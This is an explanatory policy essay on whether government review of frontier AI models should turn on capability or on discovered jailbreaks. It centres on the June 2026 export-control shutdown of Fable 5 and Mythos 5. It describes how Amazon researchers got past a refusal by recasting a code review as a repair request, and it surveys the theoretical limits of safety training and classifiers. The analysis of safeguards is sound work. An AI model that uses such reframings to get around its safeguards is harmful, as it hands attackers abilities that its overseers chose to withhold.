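# Should government review of frontier AI models be triggered by what a model can do or by whether it can be jailbroken?

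## The models, the safeguards and the June 2026 shutdown

Governments have begun to review frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because some can now help an attacker break into computer systems. The question is whether a review should be triggered by what a model can do or by the discovery that users can get past its developer's safeguards.

The question came up in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Export controls are rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon had told the government. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1.

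Arguments about the episode often conflate two separate decisions. The trigger is the fact about a model that starts a government review. The release standard is the set of requirements a model under review must meet before its developer may deploy it. A government could open a review because a model scores above a set level on hacking tests, then clear the model because its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. It could also open a review because of a reported bypass, then close it after finding that the bypass gives an attacker nothing new. Someone who rejects bypasses as a trigger may therefore still want strong safeguards as a condition of release.

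The June case involved both tests. A reported bypass triggered it, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites an administration official who said other companies' models had escaped the same treatment because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official added that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Officials published no definition of that level.

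### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and computer code and then produce text and code in reply to a user's request, or prompt. The skills that make such models useful for repairing software are also useful for attacking it. For example, a company's security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to list a program's weak points. Security specialists call such abilities dual use.

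Safeguards are all the measures developers use to prevent people from misusing a model's abilities. Anthropic uses four layers for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, monitoring and access controls.

Safety training, or refusal training, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, such as writing an attack program, even when it is able to carry them out. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous, regardless of what the main model would have done. Monitoring means searching stored conversations for patterns of misuse, including attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, so that the developer can stop them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose. Access controls determine who may use a model.

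None of these layers removes the model's ability. Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond, but much of the knowledge it is trained to withhold stays in place, which is why rewording a request can bring it out again. A classifier does not alter the main model, so the full ability is still there if the classifier misses a request or the developer turns it off.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A user might wrap a request in a story, split it into harmless-looking pieces or present it as a routine repair job. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours, so that one technique might help a user break into a network, move through it and hide the traces. Some people call a model "jailbreakable" if at least one jailbreak works on it, while others treat it as a matter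 of degree, which depends on how much effort a jailbreak takes and how much it yields.

A classifier can block harmless requests or let dangerous ones through, and the developer has to choose which error to prefer. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four bands. Ransomware and other malware are prohibited uses. Exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and penetration testing, in which a hired expert attacks a client's system to find its flaws, are high-risk dual use. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block both of these bands. Finding flaws that other available models can also find is low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but knowingly blocks a large share of them as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Debugging and other everyday work are benign, though the classifiers sometimes block these requests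 by mistake. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in the safety margin therefore gives the user help that Anthropic would have been fairly content to allow.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic had not released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In April 2026 it gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and patch security flaws in their own software before attackers find them. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) count 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial firms, followed by about 40 more US software companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad.

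In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it said share the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the existing Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions.

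Anthropic's own tests show how much of the difference between the two products comes from the classifiers. On skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 only matched Opus 4.8, approximately, because the classifiers caught the tasks and passed them down. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in the comparison Anthropic published at launch, so the result describes what an ordinary user gets, not what a determined attacker might get. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), like some other press accounts, calls Fable 5 a weaker version of Mythos. That fairly describes what a user can normally get from it on hacking tasks, but the underlying model is no weaker, which is why a bypass of Fable 5 alarmed officials about Mythos.

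Anthropic wrote at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make any remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It kept the same design for Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September 2026, again choosing a wide safety margin and accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

### From June 9 to July 1

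Relations between Anthropic and the administration were strained before the launch. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organisations to the approved Glasswing list. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked the firm's access without needing a threat.

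Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. While testing Fable 5 that week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all companies' frontier models.

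On Friday, June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic and demanded action. Anthropic then received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed letter", which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. Bloomberg News, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, in a story carried by News Times (2026).

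The letter's text restricted only foreign access. But US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export", so the requirement covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, understood that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

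Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The first talks reached an impasse two days later. On the evening of June 18, both models were still offline, with no public date for their return.

Lutnick partly relented on Friday, June 26, and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on a list attached to his letter. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model again. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it was the version with more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

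On June 30, Commerce withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. In a post on X, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with someone who should not have it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It restored Mythos 5 more slowly and, although it no longer needed a licence, continued to consult the government before giving the model to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

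### The terms of the return

Anthropic made promises about its future conduct and added a new classifier, trained in close collaboration with the government, to catch the behaviour that Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is the company's own and covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 then answers them.

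Lutnick's June 30 letter is based on three commitments from Anthropic, as listed by the law firm Spencer Fane: to proactively find and address security risks, to help the government develop standards and protocols for releasing its current and future models, and to report malicious activity to officials. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change. This gives Commerce a way to enforce the commitments, even though no statute requires a company to make them.

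Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and more specific. The company will give designated government partners early access to certain future models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and hand over the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It will supply staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry and a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has begun drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

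The promise of early access for testing applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", which is a loosely worded capability trigger. A jailbreak or a pattern of misuse triggers the duty to notify. The settlement therefore includes both kinds of trigger, although the dispute was over a jailbreak.

### Where the accounts conflict

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government approved the launch. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A few days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that Anthropic notified the government several times of the planned release and the government did not object. Neither report quotes a document. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had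 tried without success to get Anthropic to pause the release. Axios' later reporting dates the efforts to have the model pulled to June 12, three days after the launch, which would not contradict the company's account of the days before it. Government agencies may also have disagreed with each other. The National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

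Accounts of the hours before the letter differ further. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, wrote on June 13 that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". In the same report, a source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

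These accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. In both, Anthropic played down the finding, and the models did stay up until after the letter arrived. It is still disputed whether officials first offered the company a real chance to repair the safeguards, and whether it turned that chance down. If it did, as some officials say, the review began partly because of the developer's behavior, which is separate from both the model's ability and its safeguards.

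The stated reasons for the order also vary. Officials told reporters that the jailbreak had prompted it. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick's letter referred to possible use by military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics. These reports are compatible if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it. Semafor's sources, cited by Tom's Hardware, also described a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

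Accounts of the repair also differ. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first round of changes and obtained further fixes before signing off. The agencies may have thought the safeguards were strong compared with those of other models but still too weak for this one. In the passages of his letters quoted in the press, Lutnick doesn't specify how resistant to jailbreaks the models had to be, and on the day he lifted the controls Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

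## The case for acting when safeguards fail

The passages of Lutnick's letters that reached the press contain little argument. David Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on June 13, the day after the models went offline. Sacks was no longer AI czar but co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the post was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. His account is therefore that of a well-placed ally, and the officials who made the decision may have reasoned differently.

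Sacks wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails" and that if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's cyber abilities will get them (quoted by the blogger mjtsai, 2026, in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*).

### Why a bypass of Fable 5 mattered

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mythos's hacking ability is too dangerous for general release.
2. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability, and only its safeguards make it fit for the public.
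3. Researchers have found a way past those safeguards.
4. Until the developer repairs them, the public should not have the model.

Anthropic had more or less granted the claims about the danger and the role of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that it had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public. Even after the dispute ended, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It said the safeguards kept Fable 5 from offering attackers any such unique ability.

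Sacks emphasized this, writing that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, asked the government to regulate it and championed the guardrails on Fable. "Cyberweapon" is a loaded word for a model that Anthropic gave to companies so they could repair their software, but the argument requires only that Anthropic thought the ability too dangerous to give to everyone.

The claim that the safeguards had failed is harder to settle. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the bypass did not give anyone Mythos's special abilities, and Sacks's argument seems to fail at this step.

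But a bypass can also be evidence about the safeguards, whatever the model produces as a result. Suppose an inspector gets through the fence of a munitions depot and comes out with a broom. The depot has lost nothing of value, but its owner now has reason to worry about the fence. How worried the owner should be depends on whether the same gap leads to the munitions.

Anthropic says the safety margin is wide enough that a user can get past the outer edge of what the classifiers block without reaching the dangerous requests further in. The company's June 12 statement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, says that the US government, UK AISI (the British government body that tests frontier models), private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is decent evidence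 that the safeguards around the most dangerous requests were holding in June. It doesn't show that they would keep holding, and Anthropic itself wrote that someone would probably get through.

### A danger line inside the argument

By Sacks's reasoning, a jailbreak matters only if the model is too dangerous to release without safeguards. A jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.8 gives the user the capabilities of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was already willing to offer as the fallback for blocked requests. This is consistent with the official's remark that other companies' models had not passed the bar set by Mythos. Sacks is therefore committed to recalling a jailbroken model only if it is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

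Somebody has to draw that line, however, and in June Sacks based it on Anthropic's own warnings. A government that relied on such warnings would treat frank developers most harshly, because a company that played down the same ability would give officials no admission to use against it. The government would therefore need to measure the ability itself.

Two commentators whom mjtsai quotes base their arguments on what models can do rather than on the bypass. Dare Obasanjo thought export controls "totally reasonable" if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, and compared them with the Biden administration's controls on Nvidia's chips. But he added that barring Anthropic's own foreign employees looked more like retaliation. The analyst Ben Thompson dismissed the objection that Mythos was not powerful enough to justify the order, because some later model soon would be. His argument is a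 reason for the government to prepare for stronger models, but it gives little support to shutting down Mythos on June 12.

Sacks's argument also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already ran without the cyber safeguards, so officials learned nothing new about it from a hole in Fable 5's safeguards. Concern about who had access would explain the decision better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion of China-linked access, and Tom's Hardware adds that outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach. If those concerns drove the decision on Mythos 5, the order combined two cases, and only the one against Fable 5 depended on a jailbreak.

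### The complaint about Anthropic's conduct

Officials also objected to how Anthropic behaved before and after the finding. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." Anthropic had acknowledged that possibility in writing at launch but judged the remaining risk acceptable. The official was in effect rejecting that judgement, but gave no reason in the quoted remarks.

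The complaint about the company's response is stronger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overly confident, and that there would have been no order if it had taken the report seriously and "moved to fix or pause access". Anthropic expects people to get past some safeguards and relies on noticing and responding when they do, a strategy usually called defence in depth. A developer that dismisses a credible report therefore weakens one of its layers of protection. Whether Anthropic did so is still disputed.

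Fortune (2026), drawing on *Politico*, reports that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises a *Politico* account of tense calls between Amodei and several senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei did not persuade them, because they felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, though it does not report what they said.

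### Three different demands

Press reports attribute three demands to the administration, and they differ greatly in what they would require of a developer.

The most modest demand is that Anthropic repair the bypass Amazon found, or withdraw the model until it had. This demand has the best support. Sacks described it in his post, Herrera and Nolan report it, and Axios' source spoke of fixing or pausing. It is less certain that officials offered the option of a repair before issuing the order, because Anthropic gives a different account of the first call.

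A broader demand, which came up once the talks were under way, was that Anthropic keep looking for bypasses and tell the government about them. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Politico* report of June 18 that the two sides were working on a joint framework for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger. In his letter of June 30, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Both the framework and the agreement are based on the expectation that people will keep finding jailbreaks.

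The most demanding version would permit no bypass. Herrera and Nolan, citing press accounts, write that officials insisted on guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. Axios describes making the models impossible to jailbreak as "one option" but notes that this may not be achievable. It cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said that, failing this, the solution might just be a change of attitude at Anthropic. Neither report quotes an official making the demand. Such a demand is also hard to reconcile with another remark Sacks made that weekend, that the administration thought the issue serious but "easily resolved". Many security experts believe that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that required one would be banning every model above the danger line.

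The June 30 settlement combines a repair with continued searching for jailbreaks and reporting of them. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time. The company also promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers submit security flaws. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic repeated that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and said it expected people to find more, including some harmful ones. If officials had ever required guardrails that nobody could circumvent, they had dropped that requirement by then.

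### How bad must a failure be?

The government acted on a finding by researchers three days after the launch, without waiting for an attack. One argument for acting this early is that an attacker who discovers a bypass has good reason to keep it secret, so the first public sign may be a break-in at a bank or a power company. Monitoring helps, but it may detect misuse only after the model has given the attacker an answer. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to reverse than a mistaken delay. A developer can switch a model back on within a day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 once it had permission, but nobody can recall stolen data or an attack program that is already circulating.

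This is a good argument for some power to act before harm occurs. But to justify a particular order, officials also need to say how serious a safeguard failure must be, and Sacks's post is little help with that. He wrote that Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small". That is a reasonable view of a developer's duty to make repairs. But because someone will always find a small bypass, developers could not meet the same standard if officials used it to decide when to shut models down.

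Public information about Amazon's finding suggests a small safeguard failure. The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company calls all of this routine defensive work. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and describes the output as scripts for testing repairs. But a script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack, and Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development, among other things. The officials therefore had some basis for saying that a safeguard had failed, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new.

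That justified the order if any bypass is enough. If the bypass must give an attacker something that other available models would not, Anthropic's tests count against the order, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. A rule that required a universal jailbreak would not have covered the case, since no tester had found one.

The government may have had evidence of something worse. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that officials were worried about prompts that could get around safeguards against biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, but that little had come out about what Amazon had found (Sy and Hudgins, June 16). The National Security Agency's reasons are also hard to assess from outside. It was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released, so its concern cannot have begun with Amazon's bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary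 for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Secrecy is understandable while a bypass still works, since publishing the details would help attackers. There is less need for it once the developer has blocked the technique. By June 30 Anthropic had blocked it in nearly all cases, so the government could have explained its concern with much less risk.

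A precautionary rule must also account for the danger of taking a model away. The order interrupted the Glasswing partners' defensive work for at least two weeks, and thezvi argued that each day without Mythos cost defenders time they needed. He still accepted that the White House must be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline when it has a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. He thought Anthropic was right to take Fable 5 down, but that the government's claims then had to withstand examination and did not.

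That concession suggests a narrower version of the administration's case that is easier to defend. On the afternoon of June 12, officials had a credible report of a bypass and could not be sure how far it went. Anthropic had called the model's underlying ability too dangerous for the public. A pause of a few days to investigate would have been a modest precaution. But the order had no end date, and Commerce kept Fable 5 under control for 18 days. Part of the delay came from the repairs, since government testers reportedly rejected Anthropic's first attempt. Still, the longer a shutdown lasts, the less uncertainty justifies it, because officials have had time to test what the bypass unlocks.

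## The case that jailbreaks cannot be the test

In a statement on June 12, the evening the order arrived, Anthropic disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak should lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier company. It reasoned that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks too. A government that recalled models for having a jailbreak would therefore have to recall all of them.

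Many security specialists agreed. AI Village, which has run public tests of AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON, makes the broadest version of the argument in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It calls jailbreaks "a fundamental limitation of LLMs", compares them to the models' tendency to make things up, and concludes that nobody could apply a standard of perfect resistance consistently across frontier models. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) likewise writes in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* that there is no foolproof way to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks, and that the problem is not unique to Anthropic.

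On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, sent an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a security researcher at Nvidia, and Moussouris. The letter stayed open for signature, and SC Media put the number above 100.

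Accounts differ on how much the signatories wanted. SC Media reports that they asked officials to lift the controls. Moussouris adds that they wanted officials to re-examine the analysis behind the order. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* describes them as also calling for rules made through an open democratic process and informed by independent research. None of these accounts has the signatories asking the government to leave frontier models alone. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that states have a right to regulate the technology, and Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process.

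The critics tended to conflate several claims. One was that every model can be jailbroken, which is an objection to the standard regardless of what Amazon found. Another was that other models can do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, which is an objection to how seriously officials took this one finding. Moussouris also argued that the model was doing what it was supposed to do, so there was nothing to fix.

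### What Amazon's researchers did

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris gives the fullest public description of the research. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with deliberately planted ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to fix the code, Fable 5 helped, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

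Anthropic ran the same material through other models and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. It tested eight models on the one exploit demonstration, three of them from earlier Opus and Sonnet generations, and reports that all eight could reproduce it.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of Anthropic's comparison. Moussouris told TechCrunch, as quoted by Emerging Pictures, that other models can find the bugs used in Amazon's report. According to an *Atlantic* article quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, she said that Anthropic, which had shown her the report, was not paying her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Her fellow signatories had not read it, and AI Village based its account on Anthropic's public statement, so the number of signatories adds little evidence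 about what Amazon found. However, Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted a false comparison.

Even if the comparison is accurate, a task that Claude Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic's tests don't show what the same technique would have produced on a harder target, where the model underneath Fable 5 far outperforms Haiku.

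thezvi proposed an experiment to settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 user did better, the technique gave real uplift, meaning help beyond what other available tools provide. thezvi expected no difference. Anthropic later wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability, but the tests it described used only the material in Amazon's report.

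Moussouris's descriptions of the method are not quite consistent. She denies on her company's website that asking a model to fix code is a guardrail bypass. But she told TechCrunch that the method was "a guardrail bypass technique" and that other models often don't need one, because they answer the direct question. The two remarks can largely be reconciled. The researchers did get past a refusal, which makes the technique a narrow jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but the refusal covered work that rival models do on request.

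### Finding, fixing and testing a flaw

Suppose a website has a form that should accept only a customer's name but will also run a command typed into it. To fix the site, an engineer has to find the faulty line, work out what an outsider could do with it, and rewrite it. She then types a command into the form to confirm that the old version runs it and the new one doesn't. An attacker needs all of these steps except the rewriting. Even the rewritten line helps him, because it shows where the flaw is in copies of the site that haven't been updated.

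Moussouris calls this the "find, fix, and test loop" and says defenders run it every day. She concludes that a developer cannot remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing bugs and checking patches. Willison (2026) adds in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Anthropic writes that it wants defenders to scan their own code for flaws, and that the same scan could be the first step of an attack. The difference is often who owns the code and what the user plans to do next, and it may be impossible for a classifier to determine either from the request.

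The overlap between defensive and offensive uses shrinks as an attack proceeds. Stamos told Axios that a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw is real, helps both defenders and attackers. He said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attack chains, in which a model carries out a whole break-in by itself. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find every security bug, and that Amazon had not claimed anyone could. The defensive argument is therefore strong for reviewing and repairing code but much weaker for automated break-ins. Moussouris herself would keep some guardrails and drop those most likely to obstruct defenders.

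Fixing a jailbreak of this kind therefore also hinders legitimate work. When Fable 5 returned in July with its new classifier, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* complained that it handed routine coding and debugging to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have no better model to turn to. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many extra requests the classifier blocks, so it is hard to tell how much defensive work was lost.

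Delays matter because attackers are getting faster. AI Village writes that attackers are exploiting flaws in software libraries sooner after they are reported, and that many independent developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up. Many of these developers are not US citizens, so an order aimed at foreigners affects them directly. Moussouris saw a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013, its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that later helped win exemptions for defensive work.

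### Why training and filters leave gaps

The claim that every model can be jailbroken is based on experience, and some mathematics supports it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains the intuition behind it. A model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples. Better examples make the learned boundary more accurate, but it never matches the intended one everywhere, and attackers can look for places where the two differ.

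Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove something more precise about safety training. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

P = (1 − α)P₊ + αP₋

P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities assigned by its well-behaved and ill-behaved parts, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part. Safety training makes α small. But prompt text that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ shifts weight towards the ill-behaved part, much as new evidence shifts a belief. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero and the two parts differ enough, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. The length of prompt that suffices grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly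 doubles the part of the length that depends on α.

The proof assumes that a real model can be divided in this way and that training never reduces α to zero. It shows that a suitable prompt exists but does not estimate how much effort an attacker would need to find it. It also covers only the model itself, without any classifier or monitoring.

Filters that judge a text by its meaning face a different difficulty. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) draws on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in some given way. A model that writes programs can therefore produce code that a filter cannot reliably classify. The paper also points out that a user may do harm with several outputs that are each acceptable on their own.

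This result applies to a filter that has to be right about every program. A developer can instead have the filter refuse anything it cannot confirm is safe, roughly as Anthropic's safety margin does, and accept that it will block many harmless requests. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which still stops a lot of malware. Glukhov and colleagues don't conclude that protection is futile, but recommend treating misuse as a problem of computer security, where engineers expect individual defences to fail.

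In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) studied filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. They prove that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones. They also identify a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems take a long time to solve by any method.

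Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems, so the assumption about computing power is realistic. But the theorem only establishes that some models have this weakness, and Fable 5 may or may not be one of them. The theorem covers only filters that sit outside the model, and CNAS notes that developers also use classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It also doesn't account for a company that notices a run of suspicious requests and closes the account. How hard it is to jailbreak a real product with all its safeguards switched on remains unknown.

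None of these theorems proves that every useful model can be jailbroken, but they give good reasons to doubt that any developer will achieve full resistance soon. They also don't show whether jailbreaking a particular model takes an afternoon or a year of expert work, which is what an attacker would most want to know. CNAS accepts that all models are vulnerable in principle but thinks developers can make them much harder to jailbreak in practice.

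### Testing the argument

The critics are right about a simple yes-or-no rule under which the government stops any model that can be jailbroken. If every model can be jailbroken, the rule does not separate any model from the others. Officials must then stop them all or choose among them on some other ground, which becomes the real test. thezvi asked on the first weekend who would be next if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. CNAS reports that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of testing, yet Commerce's first order of this kind was against Anthropic in June.

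A defender of the order could reply that officials acted on the discovery of a particular jailbreak, not on the general possibility of one. A reported jailbreak is a fair reason to investigate a model but a poor reason to take it offline automatically, because the number of jailbreaks found depends on how hard people search. A company that invites outsiders to attack its model will receive more reports than a company that doesn't. If any report could lead to the model being taken offline, the company would have good reason to stop inviting them.

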